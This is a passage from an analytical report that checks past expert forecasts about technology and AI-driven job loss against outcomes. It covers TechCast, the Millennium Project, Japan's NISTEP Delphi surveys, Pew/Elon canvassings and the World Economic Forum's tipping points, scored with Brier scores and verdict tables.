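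Routine work is a better test, at least in principle. Its share of US jobs fell from 56% in 1982 to 44% in 2012, a decline of about a fifth in 30 years. The panel expected the OECD share to halve in 18 years. That would be a much faster decline, and the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied show no sign of it so far, since employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown since 2022. But exposed jobs are not the same as routine jobs, so the forecast remains open. The unemployment forecast is off track, because the OECD rate was 5.0% in April 2026 and would have to more than double in four years to match it.

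The TechCast and Millennium Project surveys are not fully independent evidence of what futurists believed. The Millennium Project (2019) lists Halal among the advisers to its study of work. The pessimistic TechCast essay also cites Oxford's estimates of how many jobs machines could take over.

### TechCast's dated forecasts

TechCast's experts had already forecast, with 61% confidence, that OECD unemployment would rise to 10% by 2021, plus or minus three years. The rate stayed below 10% from 2018 to 2024, even at its pandemic peak in April 2020. In September 2022 it was 4.9%, 5.1 points below the forecast. A forecast of no change from October 2016 would have been only 1.3 points too high.

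If the experts' 61% confidence was a probability that unemployment would reach 10% within the window, their forecast has a Brier score of 0.61², or 0.37. That is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%, although skill is hard to judge from a single score. Their caution did limit the penalty, since an expert who had been 90% sure would have scored 0.81.

The second forecast is much harder to judge. Halal and colleagues write that AI and robotics would replace 30% of routine knowledge work by about 2025. Halal (2016), in *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change*, gives the margin as six years either way, so the forecast isn't due until the end of 2031. What would count as success is also unclear, and there are at least three possibilities:

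- If 30% of routine office jobs had to disappear, the forecast had not come true by 2025. Nothing in the employment record resembles a loss on that scale.
- If AI had to do 30% of the tasks, while people kept their jobs and did other things, the answer is unknown. Nobody measures this share.
- If 30% of possible users had to adopt AI, the forecast came true. In an undated article, Halal defines the point at which a technology enters the mainstream as 30% adoption. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) reports that the share of businesses using AI in at least one function rose from 55% in 2022 to 88%.

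The word "replace" fits the first two meanings better, and Halal and colleagues' heading for the forecast refers to a 30% decrease. A fair verdict is that the forecast is not yet due, and that the job-loss version was wrong about its central date. The forecast deserves some credit for timing, because in 2016 TechCast expected AI to become a serious presence in office work around the mid-2020s, and it did.

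Halal's 2016 slides also list probabilities for unlikely events. The experts gave a global pandemic a 16% chance and the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence takes off beyond human control or understanding, a 51% chance. The slides include no deadlines for these events, so neither forecast can be given a Brier score, even though a pandemic began less than four years later.

### Was TechCast accurate to within three years?

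Halal and colleagues write that TechCast's forecasts had an average error of about +1/−3 years at ten years out, which would be a remarkable record. They cite Halal's 2013 article for the figure, but its abstract doesn't mention an accuracy test. Neither they nor the 2016 slides, which repeat the figure, name the events that TechCast checked or the people who judged them.

TechCast had earlier claimed a margin of error of three years either way. In KMWorld's *The Future of the Future*, the project's staff justified this by saying that their repeated forecasts of the same technologies varied by about three years on average. They also said they had recorded the "arrivals" of several technologies, all roughly within three years of the forecast date.

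The first finding measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a panel could give the same wrong date in every survey. The second comes closer to testing accuracy, but TechCast judged its own forecasts and did not list the events. *The GWU Forecast of Emerging Technologies*, which describes the project's forerunner, covered 85 technologies, so "several" arrivals may be a small share of the total.

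Measuring error only for technologies that have arrived also makes forecasts look more accurate than they were. Suppose a panel forecasts that ten technologies will arrive in 2015, and by 2016 three have arrived on time and seven have not arrived. The average error is close to zero because the seven have no arrival date and are left out. Each stays out until it arrives, so the longest delays are excluded for the most time.

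In the undated article, Halal also mentions "validation studies" without naming any, and says the US National Academies cited TechCast as one of the three best systems in the world. *Evaluating Existing Persistent Forecasting Systems*, a National Academies report, does examine TechCast and two other systems, but it doesn't rank them as the world's best or test their accuracy. The National Academies committee chose the three because they covered several fields of technology, consulted many experts and gave the committee access to the system and its staff. It praised TechCast as simple, flexible and easy to use, but found it unclear how experts qualified for the panel, since some had nominated themselves. It concluded that TechCast "partially meets" the standard of an ideal system.

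Some of TechCast's older forecasts can now serve as an independent check. Halal (2006), in *Technology's Promise*, published dates for dozens of technologies. These are six of the easier ones to judge:

| Forecast from 2006 | Date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the world has access to phones, TV, the internet and other information technology | 2016 | Six billion mobile phones by 2016 | Right |
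| Quantum computers are on sale | 2021 ± 5 years | Companies were selling access before 2021 | Right |
| 30% adoption of hybrid cars | 2012–2018 | About 3% of new cars in 2020 | Wrong |
| Hypersonic planes make 30% of long flights | 2020 | No such airliner in service | Wrong |
| A moon base and people on Mars | About 2025 | Neither by late 2026 | Wrong |
| 30% of highway traffic uses automated roads | 2025 ± 5 years | Still rare in 2026 | Not yet due, off track |

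The hybrid sales figure comes from Ionescu (2021), *Hybrid Car Sales Fail to Meet Predictions*. The midpoint of the forecast window was nine years after the forecast, so this is close to a ten-year test. Five years after that midpoint, hybrids were still at a tenth of the forecast level. Hypersonic airliners are six years late and have still not arrived. Six hand-picked forecasts can't establish the project's average error, but they include a kind of failure that would be missed by only counting which technologies arrived.

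Industry insiders were no better at forecasting hybrids. Ionescu reports that IBM surveyed 125 car executives in 2008 about the cars of 2020, and the resulting report predicted that every new car would be a hybrid. TechCast's forecast was 30%.

TechCast's successful forecasts in the table were about computing and communications, while the failed ones depended on new vehicles, roads or spacecraft. Its 2016 forecast that half the world would be online by 2019 was also about right. The job forecasts fit this pattern, as TechCast was roughly right about when offices would adopt AI but wrong about unemployment. Software can spread quickly through computers and phones that people already own, but changing how a whole economy works takes many more steps.

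### Warnings and predictions

The Millennium Project would object that its panel was giving a warning, meant to get governments to act. Its May 2015 press release, *The Nature of Work will Change or the World Faces Massive Unemployment*, quotes its chief executive, Jerome Glenn: "Such a disaster is not inevitable." If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it has served its purpose even though the forecast turns out wrong.

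This defence has some force for 2050. The panel stated its assumptions, and governments have decades to change course. Just under 60% of participants thought a basic income would be indispensable or very important in the long term. If many countries adopt one, the assumption that social systems stay the same will be wrong, and the 24% forecast will no longer be a fair test of the panel.

In their forecast for 2020, participants expected unemployment to rise if nothing fundamental changed. That condition held, but unemployment fell between 2015 and 2019. The warning can't have averted the rise, because the reforms the panel called for weren't made.

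The forecasters sometimes presented the numbers as predictions rather than possibilities. The question asked what "could" happen, but Daheim and Wintermann write that the experts "anticipated" the rise to 11%. The press release called large-scale unemployment "very likely" by 2050 unless political, economic and educational systems changed. It is even harder to defend TechCast's forecasts as mere possibilities, because Halal and colleagues called their main scenario the most likely one, attached a confidence level to the unemployment forecast and advertised their accuracy to clients. Hines thinks the best chance to test futurists' accuracy comes when clients ask for a most probable forecast, and TechCast's forecasts are of that kind.

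The Millennium Project later moved from numerical forecasts to scenarios. Its Work/Technology 2050 study, published in 2019, drew on nine Real-Time Delphis and more than 450 participants from over 50 countries to produce three scenarios for 2050. In the first, governments responded unevenly, and unemployment is high where they failed to plan. In the second, governments ignored the arrival of AI that can do most kinds of thinking, unemployment soared in the 2030s, and political turmoil followed. In the third, governments prepared early, phased in basic incomes and encouraged self-employment, which let people choose work they found meaningful. Participants in about 30 workshops across some 20 countries discussed the scenarios, and the project eventually assessed 93 possible actions, from lifelong education to national agencies for technology forecasting.

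The Millennium Project says the study is about what people could do, "rather than how many people will be unemployed by when", so the scenarios are best judged as aids to planning. Unlike most job forecasts of the 2010s, they distinguish between AI that handles narrow tasks and AI with general abilities.

But the same report also states that "a growing body" of AI experts believe half the world could be unemployed by 2050, under nearly the same conditions as in the 2015 question. The panel's average answer to that question had been 24%, and some participants at the upper end had answered 50%. Someone who read only the later report would think that experts expected twice as much unemployment as the panel did.

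Governments also need a probability to respond sensibly to a warning. Preparing for mass unemployment is worthwhile if the chance of it, multiplied by the harm that preparation would prevent, exceeds the cost of preparing. Even a 5% chance might justify a great deal of spending. The Millennium Project's 11% was a level of unemployment, not a probability, so a finance minister could not use it to judge how worried to be. The organisers could have asked how likely it was that world unemployment would exceed 10% in 2020. An expert who answered 15% would have given a serious warning and, since the actual rate was 6.6%, would still have had a Brier score of only 0.02.

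## Government technology Delphis in Japan and South Korea

About every five years, Japan's government asks thousands of scientists and engineers when new technologies will arrive. Roughly 70% of the topics in its older surveys have since come true, though most only in part. On a stricter test of 12 AI and robotics topics from the survey published in 2010, four had arrived by the date the experts gave, five had not, and three are too vague to judge. South Korea's science planning institute, KISTEP, also runs national foresight surveys, but the forecasts scored below are all Japanese.

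### How the Japanese surveys work

NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) describes a two-round Delphi with 832 topics. A topic is a sentence or two about a future technology or social system, such as a robot that helps around the house. Twelve panels with 135 members wrote the topics. They started from national and global problems, picked keywords, grouped them into areas and wrote several topics for each area. About 2,900 experts answered in November 2009 and February 2010. Nearly half worked at universities and 29% at companies, and only 8% were under 40.

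Many respondents predicted dates for technologies outside their specialty. Of the 145 people who answered the second-round question about the household robot, 8% rated their own expertise as high and 63% as low.

For most topics, NISTEP asked experts when the technology would work somewhere in the world (technical realisation) and when it would be "applicable/widely used in Japan" (social realisation), which NISTEP also defines as being available as a product or service. Experts ticked a period, such as 2021–2030, and the published forecast is the median. A forecast of 2026 is therefore an estimate of where the middle answer fell within a ten-year period.

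The tenth survey was larger. According to NISTEP's *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測* (2015), 4,309 experts gave dates for 932 topics in eight fields through a web questionnaire that opened in September 2014. Committees of about ten specialists per field drew up the topics, partly from earlier surveys. This time respondents gave an exact year, up to 2050. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, report that repeating the questions after respondents had seen the group's answers moved the dates of about 20% of topics two or three years later.

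### Twelve AI and robotics topics from 2010

岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, counted the topics that use the term "artificial intelligence" in Japan's Delphi surveys and found 14 in 1992, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. The two NISTEP researchers link the rises to past booms in AI, which suggests that topic writers follow the fashions of their time. The 2010 panels wrote about machines that translate, recognise images and drive, but did not call them AI.

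The 12 topics below come from the English summary of the 2010 survey, and anyone can repeat the selection:

1. Take the 146 topics of panels 1 and 2, which cover electronics and information technology.
2. Keep those whose wording includes "robot", "translation", "image recognition", "automatic driving" or "autopilot system".
3. Drop any with a technical date after 2026, and any in which a person operates the robot by remote control.

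A technical forecast is right if the technology existed anywhere in the world by the end of the forecast year.

| Topic | Technical date | Verdict | Situation by that date | Date for use in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out a person's face in a crowd | 2015 | Right | British police scanned a festival crowd in 2015 | 2022 |
| Robot that helps with care and housework in ordinary homes | 2018 | Wrong | Home robots did single chores, such as vacuuming | 2026 |
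| Robot that finds and rescues disaster survivors | 2019 | Wrong | Robots helped to search, but people did the rescuing | 2027 |
| Teleconference system that translates, invites suitable experts and guides the discussion | 2019 | Wrong | Only the translation existed | 2026 |
| Multilingual translation based on text collected automatically from websites worldwide | 2020 | Right | Facebook released such a model for 100 languages in 2020 | 2028 |
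| Translation that learns names and cultural background by itself | 2020 | Not resolvable | No clear test of "cultural background" | 2029 |
| Software that turns an old film into a script, including scenery and props | 2020 | Wrong | Possible from about 2024 | 2030 |
| Robot that copes with complicated factory or farm work | 2020 | Not resolvable | No clear test of "complicated" | 2029 |
| Robot that predicts risks and guides elderly people on outings | 2020 | Not resolvable | Phone apps did some of this, and may or may not count | 2028 |
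| Automatic driving in a special lane that triples the use of highways | 2020 | Wrong | No highway had achieved this | 2031 |
| Robot that makes everyday conversation and keeps people company | 2021 | Right | Mixi, a Japanese company, began selling one in 2021 | 2030 |
| Vehicle that takes passengers to a destination they enter | 2021 | Right | Waymo opened driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020 | 2035 |

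The experts predicted language and image technology best, and even their wrong dates there could be close. Software that can describe a whole film arrived about four years late. The robot household helper, by contrast, is eight years late and still isn't an ordinary product, and rescue teams still have no robot that can do their job. TechCast's experts also predicted new vehicles and spacecraft too early. The main exception among physical machines is the driverless taxi, although in 2021 it worked only in a small area.

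Only three of the forecast dates for use in Japan have passed. Japanese firms were selling face recognition systems well before 2022, so that forecast was right. The household robot forecast was wrong again. The teleconference system forecast can't be judged because, although a general AI agent can now carry out each step, it is unclear whether that makes it the system the panel had in mind.

A different choice of words would change the list. For example, the list leaves out a tool that halves the human work in building very large software, which the experts expected to be technically possible by 2022. Twelve topics are also too few to give a reliable success rate for the whole survey.

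### What the 2015 survey expected of AI

The tenth survey had a separate section on AI with nine topics. NISTEP's *ICT・アナリティクス分野の調査結果* says that all the topics on vision and language, including machine translation and AI that understands speech, were forecast to be technically feasible between 2020 and 2025 and in use in society about five years later. The technical forecast was good, since by 2024 people could hold a spoken conversation with an AI model on their phones.

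Other answers were much less impressive. The average respondent thought that the technology for AI to understand 90% of a television drama was already largely there. It wasn't in 2014, and the section's author points out that the task requires a grasp of common sense, feelings and the intentions of writers and actors. Experts can evidently misjudge the present as well as the future, much as the Millennium Project's panel may have done with unemployment.

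About 95% of the computing topics had average forecast dates for technical realisation of 2025 or earlier, although the committee had written them with 2050 in mind. NISTEP suggests that experts cannot judge this field with confidence more than 10 to 15 years ahead. The dates are also early partly because the averages leave out everyone who answered "will not be realised" or "don't know". If 40% of a panel think something will never happen and the rest say 2024, the published date is 2024.

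The committee deliberately left out whether AI would surpass human experts because it preferred topics that affected daily life and industry more directly. Respondents rated AI as less important than most other areas of computing. In 2015, the survey gave readers a roughly correct date for improvements in translation, but no indication that AI was about to become the most important topic in computing.

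### How many older topics came true

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, had come true at least in part. The 12 expert panels that wrote the topics for the 2010 survey rated each old topic "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized". A topic counted as partially realized if some of its contents had come true, or if it had come true from some points of view but not others.

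The 70% depends heavily on that middle category. 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), from a Tokyo research institute known in English as the Institute for Future Engineering, gives the results roughly 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
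| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

When the surveys are weighted by their number of topics, about 71% of topics were at least partly realised and 18% were fully realised. The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey. Later surveys contained more basic science, which may take longer to produce results, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the experts got worse. Yokoo adds that the share of fully realised topics rises over time, while the unrealised 30% hardly shrinks.

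The judges could be very generous. Yokoo lists 13 topics from 1992 that they considered realised more than five years early, all of them only partly. One was AI that imitates the brain's thought processes, which the experts had expected in 2017 and the judges counted as partly realised in 2009. Another was a balance in the Earth's heat budget, achieved through cleaner energy and less waste heat, though it is hard to see what part of this had come true by 2009.

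*未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), which NISTEP commissioned from 未来工学研究所, used a more careful procedure to assess 1,596 topics from the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001. Researchers first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports. They then sent the unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and people with experience of foresight surveys made the final decision. About 70% of topics were again judged at least partly realised, with no separate figure for full realisation. In this assessment, a topic can count as partly realised if its definition is unclear but it has come true "to some degree". Under the scoring rules used for the other forecasters, such a topic would be not resolvable.

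The same leniency could raise the number of 2010 topics counted as at least partly realised by 2026 to as many as 11 of the 12. For example, a robot vacuum does some housework, and a search robot does part of a rescue. Only the highway lane topic would clearly fail.

Neither 70% figure measures whether the dates were right. Yokoo explains that the judges did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A technology forecast for 1980 that appeared in 2005 therefore counts as a success. In one of Yokoo's examples, experts in 1977 expected that by 1993 there would be a way to stop cancer from spreading. Later surveys moved the date to 1999, 2002, 2007 and finally 2023, and every survey put the breakthrough 13 to 17 years away.

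Experts also predicted some advances too late. Shortly before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which hides the forecasts of the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

No assessment gives a separate rate for AI, so the nearest comparison is between computing and other fields. Computing and communications had a high share of fully realised topics. Forecasts about health, safety and the environment did well when partly realised topics were counted, while those about transport and energy did badly. Similarly, among the 12 topics, software did better than most machines that have to move around.

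A forecast judged "not realised" can still come true later. In 2009, the judges decided that programming by voice, forecast in 1977 for 1996, had failed because few people needed it. Programmers can now tell an AI model aloud what they want, and it writes the code.

### Did two dates work better than one?

The 2010 survey forecast that driverless vehicles would arrive in 2021 somewhere in the world and in 2035 in Japan. Having separate dates makes the forecast easier to check. With a single date, a reader in 2021 could have called it right because Phoenix had driverless taxis or wrong because Tokyo had none.

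Across the 12 topics, the experts expected an average of nine years between technical success and use in Japan. The average gap was almost the same for the five robots (8.4 years) as for the five topics on language and images (8.2 years), although software usually spreads much faster than robots.

The experts' dates for software coming into use in Japan were much too late. They expected web-based multilingual translation to come into use only in 2028, but Japanese shops were selling handheld translators by 2018. Their 2020 date for technical feasibility was a better guide to when translation would be used in Japan. For the household robot, the forecast date for use was less wrong than the earlier date for technical feasibility. By 2015 the experts had cut the expected gap between feasibility and use to about five years for vision and language, which was still too long.

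The gap is also hard to interpret because one question covers invention anywhere in the world and the other covers use in Japan. If Japanese regulators delay an American invention, the gap grows even if Americans started using it at once. A further question about first use anywhere would have separated the delay between invention and first use from the delay in reaching Japan.

No study has directly tested whether asking experts for two dates produces more accurate forecasts than asking for one. NISTEP had already asked for two dates in its 2005 survey, but the official assessments only cover surveys up to 2001. In those surveys, each topic usually specified a stage, such as "development", "practical use" or "widespread use", and experts gave one date for it. A fair test would ask half of a panel the two questions and the other half a single question about use in Japan, then compare their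 errors.

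## One-round surveys of technology experts

In 2015 the World Economic Forum asked people in the technology industry when 21 changes would happen. A majority expected 20 of them by 2025. Only 15 of the 21 forecasts are clear enough to check, and 14 of those were wrong. About a year earlier, Pew and Elon University had asked experts whether AI would eliminate more jobs than it created by 2025. The experts split almost evenly, so their answers gave readers little guidance.

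### Pew's question about jobs in 2025

Smith and colleagues report that 1,896 people answered the question about jobs. Of these, 48% expected AI and robots to have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025, and 52% did not. About 84% of participants in the canvassing lived in North America. When asked about their main interest in the internet, 19% called themselves research scientists, 8% technology developers or administrators, and 7% futurists or consultants. A third chose "other". There was no category for economists, although a few took part, including Hal Varian of Google.

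The two sides largely agreed about the technology. Most people in both groups expected AI and robots to be part of daily life by 2025, and even the 52% thought machines would take over many existing jobs (gross displacement). They disagreed about the net employment effect, which depended on whether new jobs would make up for the losses.

### Which arguments held up

Many of the 52% appealed to history. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer at Google, argued that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed. Michael Kende, an economist, added that earlier waves of automation had raised productivity without reducing employment. This argument has held up so far, since unemployment in the United States and other rich countries was still low in 2025.

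Other optimists based their forecasts on what they thought machines could not do. Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, listed thinking, creativity and problem-solving among the tasks that would stay with people. Michael Glassman of Ohio State University expected people to be surprised by how limited AI was. These experts were right about employment, but their reasoning was wrong and was the optimists' weakest argument. By 2025, language models could write software, draft legal documents and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

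The argument about time was much better. Jari Arkko, who chaired the body that sets internet standards, pointed out that 2025 was only 12 years away and that some of these technologies would take a long time to deploy widely. This was true of driverless taxis. But some experts took the argument too far. Christopher Wilkinson, a retired European Union official, expected AI to remain a niche technology that didn't affect the vast majority of people, but nearly half of US workers were using it by the middle of the decade.

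The 48% mostly argued that automation was about to reach white-collar work. Tom Standage of *The Economist* thought it would make some skilled workers, such as legal clerks, obsolete. Alex Howard, a writer in Washington, named medical secretaries, transcriptionists and paralegals. They were right about the kind of work, since AI has turned out to be good at office tasks. The clearest sign of trouble in the US labour market is that firms are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI.

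The experts who predicted job losses overestimated their scale. Jerry Michalski, a technology consultant, expected people to "fall out of the system in droves". Stowe Boyd, an analyst at GigaOM Research, cited Frey and Osborne's claim that machines could affect up to half of all jobs, and thought that taxi and truck drivers would lose their work as soon as driverless vehicles became widespread. The United States still has roughly two million heavy-truck drivers.

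Many of the 48% also predicted more inequality. Justin Reich of Harvard University doubted that jobs would disappear altogether but expected the remaining jobs to be worse paid and less secure. Pay and security could decline without any net loss of jobs, so a yes-or-no question about the number of jobs could not measure this.

In 2014 Marjory Blumenthal, a science policy analyst, noted that economic shocks, such as the oil price rises of the 1970s, can dwarf the effects of technology. In 2020 the pandemic raised unemployment within a few months by more than any increase economists have traced to AI.

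The experts' forecasts about technology are easier to judge than those about jobs. Cerf thought that self-driving cars were very likely by 2025 and that a Google search would probably become a dialogue. Both forecasts were right, although the cars served only a few cities. Boyd expected that teenagers would no longer deliver pizzas, that robots would work small urban farms, and that people would look at X-rays only when several AI systems disagreed. None of this was normal by 2025. Cerf's forecasts only required the technology to exist, but Boyd's required it to replace the usual way of doing things, which takes much longer.

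### Why an even split tells a reader little

An even split could mean that almost every expert was unsure, or that both sides were certain. The published percentages can't distinguish the two.

The majority was also narrow, with about 910 people answering yes and 986 answering no. The result would have been reversed if about 40 people had switched from no to yes, or possibly if the survey had gone to a slightly different mailing list.

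The panel would have scored neither well nor badly whatever happened. Treating its 48% as the probability of a net loss gives a Brier score of 0.23 if there was no net loss and 0.27 if there was one.

The question is hard to resolve. It doesn't specify a country or a starting date, and nobody counts the jobs that AI has removed or created. It is also unclear which new jobs to attribute to AI. An engineer's job training language models clearly qualifies, but a builder's job on a data centre might not.

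Respondents noticed some of these problems. Varian said he would answer yes if "displace more jobs" meant getting rid of dull and unpleasant work, but he expected the number of jobs to stay the same as the working week got shorter. John Markoff of the *New York Times* complained that the form had no option for "too hard to predict". The forecast therefore cannot be judged right or wrong, although the employment record rules out the very large net loss that some of the 48% expected.

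Pew and Elon could have asked each expert for the probability that a particular statistic would fall, such as the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a job. That share rose from about 76% in 2013 to more than 80% in 2025. This question would not have isolated the effect of AI, but each expert's forecast could have been scored.

### The 2018 canvassing about 2030

Pew and Elon asked about AI again in the summer of 2018. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) reports the answers of 979 people. It found that 63% thought AI would enhance people's abilities and leave most people better off in 2030 than in 2018. The other 37% thought AI would reduce people's control over their lives so much that most would not be better off. According to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018), 25 respondents chose neither option.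 The percentages add up to 100%, so they must exclude these respondents.

This forecast is not yet due, and it can't be judged on or off track because "better off" is not a measured quantity. Each option also combines two claims. If AI makes people more capable but a war or recession makes them poorer, neither option is right.

Job loss was one of respondents' five main concerns. The futurist Amy Webb took part in both canvassings. In 2014 she disagreed that technology would permanently displace most of the workforce, and expected jobs to move to other sectors. In 2018 she wrote that AI would eventually leave many people "permanently out of work". The second statement is much gloomier, though it does not contradict the first. Pew and Elon did not repeat the 2014 question, so it is impossible to tell whether experts in general had become more pessimistic.

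Some of the written answers already look accurate. Judith Donath of Harvard expected that by 2030 parents would use bots to help children with homework and that people would confide in bots, and many people now do both. Pew Research Center also quotes Gary Arlen, a consultant, who expected AI to move into music and art and to cause legal disputes over the use of other people's work in machine learning. Authors, artists and publishers began suing AI companies within about five years.

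Other answers look poor, such as that of Christine Boese, a digital strategist, who thought AI's potential was "VASTLY overstated" and that it would work reliably only in pockets. Nearly a thousand people wrote free-form answers, so a few were bound to be right about almost anything, and their successes are weak evidence that the panel as a whole could forecast well.

### Elon's review of forecasts for 2020

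Elon's Imagining the Internet Center has also reviewed older canvassings. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) looked at what experts had said about 2020 in four canvassings between 2005 and 2011. They chose eight topics, described what had happened since, and interviewed nine of the original respondents, but did not score the predictions.

The eight topics contain nine statements to judge, because virtual and augmented reality covers two. The last column below shows the results under the scoring rules used for the other forecasters.

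| Statement about 2020 | Experts' answer | Finding of the review | Was the majority right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has made people more intelligent | 81% agreed | Research points both ways | Not resolvable |
| Online cooperation has made institutions much more responsive | 72% agreed | Mixed | Not resolvable |
| Work and private time have merged, and people are better off for it | 56% agreed | "Indisputably true" | Right about the merging only |
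| Virtual reality makes most people more productive but causes serious addiction | 56% agreed | Has not happened as expected | Wrong |
| Everyone on Earth can get very cheap mobile service | 56% agreed | 93% have 3G coverage or better, but prices vary hugely | Wrong |
| Virtual and augmented worlds are a popular part of life online | 55% agreed | Has not happened yet | Wrong |
| Norms require Western technology firms to protect citizens from their governments | 51% agreed | Neither this nor the opposite happened | Wrong |
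| English has displaced some languages online | 57% disagreed | The majority was "somewhat accurate" | Right |
| The internet has made people much more tolerant | 56% disagreed | Growing concern about polarisation and hate groups | Right |

The majority of experts accepted seven of these nine changes, and none of the seven clearly came true in full. The majority correctly rejected the other two. Nine statements are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the experts accepted bold claims too readily. Most of the statements also had several parts, all of which had to come true. The one about mobile service, for instance, also required networks worldwide to work together perfectly.

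Vogels and colleagues sometimes judged the experts' predictions generously. They called the statement about work and private time indisputably true because the pandemic had sent many people home to work. But the experts had agreed that workers would "willingly" remove the boundary between the two and benefit from doing so, and many of the people working from home in 2020 had no choice.

The selection is a bigger problem. The four canvassings contained 33 sets of statements about 2020, but the review covers only nine and doesn't explain why. Vogels and colleagues also often chose to interview people whose forecasts had done well. They praise Boyd for seeing in 2011 how complicated relations between governments and technology firms would become, and they interview Boese, who had been right to expect polarisation. Boyd's forecasts about pizza and farming and Boese's doubts about AI come from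 other canvassings, so the review doesn't mention them.

The interviews still help explain mistakes. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, said that futurists had treated the internet as a source of information and missed its effect on people's emotions. Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) likewise describes the effects on intelligence and emotion as "vastly underappreciated". The question in the canvassing was whether the internet would make people smarter, so even a perfect answer would not have predicted how angry it made them.

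### The Forum's 21 tipping points

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports a survey that one of the Forum's expert councils launched in March 2015. The council picked 21 "tipping points", moments when a technology would reach the mainstream, and asked executives and experts in information and communications technology when each would happen. The options ranged from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", plus "never". The council received 816 responses. The survey was separate from the Forum's Future of Jobs reports, which rely on employers' staffing plans.

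The table shows the share of respondents who expected each event by 2025. The Brier scores treat that share as if it were a probability.

| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Situation at the end of 2025 | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91.2% | Very rare, unless watches count as clothes | Wrong | 0.83 |
| 90% of people have free, unlimited storage | 91.0% | A quarter of people were still offline | Wrong | 0.83 |
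| 1 trillion sensors online | 89.2% | Nobody counts sensors | Not resolvable | n/a |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Depends on the meaning of "pharmacist" | Not resolvable | n/a |
| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 85.5% | Smart glasses were a niche product | Wrong | 0.73 |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84.4% | About 74% were online | Wrong | 0.71 |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | Some cars had many printed parts | Not resolvable | n/a |
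| First government replaces its census with big data | 82.9% | Denmark had used official registers since 1981 | Not resolvable | n/a |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | None on sale | Wrong | 0.67 |
| 5% of consumer products 3D-printed | 81.1% | Well under 1% | Wrong | 0.66 |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 80.7% | Well under three quarters | Wrong | 0.65 |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 78.8% | About 74% | Wrong | 0.62 |
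| Driverless cars are 10% of US cars | 78.2% | About 0.001% | Wrong | 0.61 |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | None | Wrong | 0.58 |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | People still ran the audits | Wrong | 0.57 |
| First tax collected via a blockchain | 73.1% | Ohio accepted bitcoin from businesses in 2018 | Right | 0.07 |
| Most internet traffic to homes is for appliances | 69.9% | Video dominated | Wrong | 0.49 |
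| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | Private cars far ahead | Wrong | 0.45 |
| First city of over 50,000 people without traffic lights | 63.7% | Thimphu in Bhutan already had none in 2015 | Not resolvable | n/a |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | 57.9% | Cryptocurrencies were worth under 5% of GDP | Wrong | 0.34 |
| First AI on a corporate board | 45.2% | Depends on what counts as a member | Not resolvable | n/a |

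Thirteen of the forecasts are about quantities, such as a share of people, cars or products. Twelve can be judged, and all were wrong. The other eight are about the first case of something, and five are too vague to score. Two of those five, the census and the city without traffic lights, had arguably come true before the survey began. The respondents presumably had something more advanced in mind, but the questions did not specify it.

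Some of the misses were much closer than others. The share of the world's population online rose from about 43% in 2015 to 74%, a large increase even though it fell short of 90%. The report's background material included more realistic forecasts than the respondents gave. One was that three quarters of the world would be online within a few years, and another, from Forrester, was that smartphones would reach 59% of people by 2019.

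The average forecast dates are also suspiciously close together. All 21 fall between 2018 and 2027, although the events range from free data storage to transplanting a 3D-printed liver. The respondents apparently expected most things to happen in about ten years, whatever the difficulty.

### Driverless cars

The driverless-car forecast was too high by a factor of thousands. Waymo, the largest US operator, told the country's road safety regulator in December 2025 that it had 3,067 robotaxis, according to EVMagz. Americans own roughly 280 million cars and trucks, so the forecast of a tenth would mean about 28 million driverless vehicles, about 9,000 times Waymo's fleet. Cars with driver-assistance systems don't count, because the Forum contrasted driverless cars with those that have people behind the wheel.

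Other companies' fleets hardly change the total. Electrek (2026) reported that most rides in Tesla's robotaxis still had a safety driver in May 2026. Amazon-backed Zoox was only beginning supervised tests in Houston and San Diego in September, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026).

The technology does work, however. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than 14 million trips that year. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, had told Pew that autonomous devices would not be truly autonomous in 12 years, which was too pessimistic about taxis. The Forum's respondents were right that driverless cars were coming but badly overestimated how fast they would spread. Domonoske and Schmitz (2026) write in *Are robotaxis finally here?* that robotaxis have arrived, "but only in some cities".

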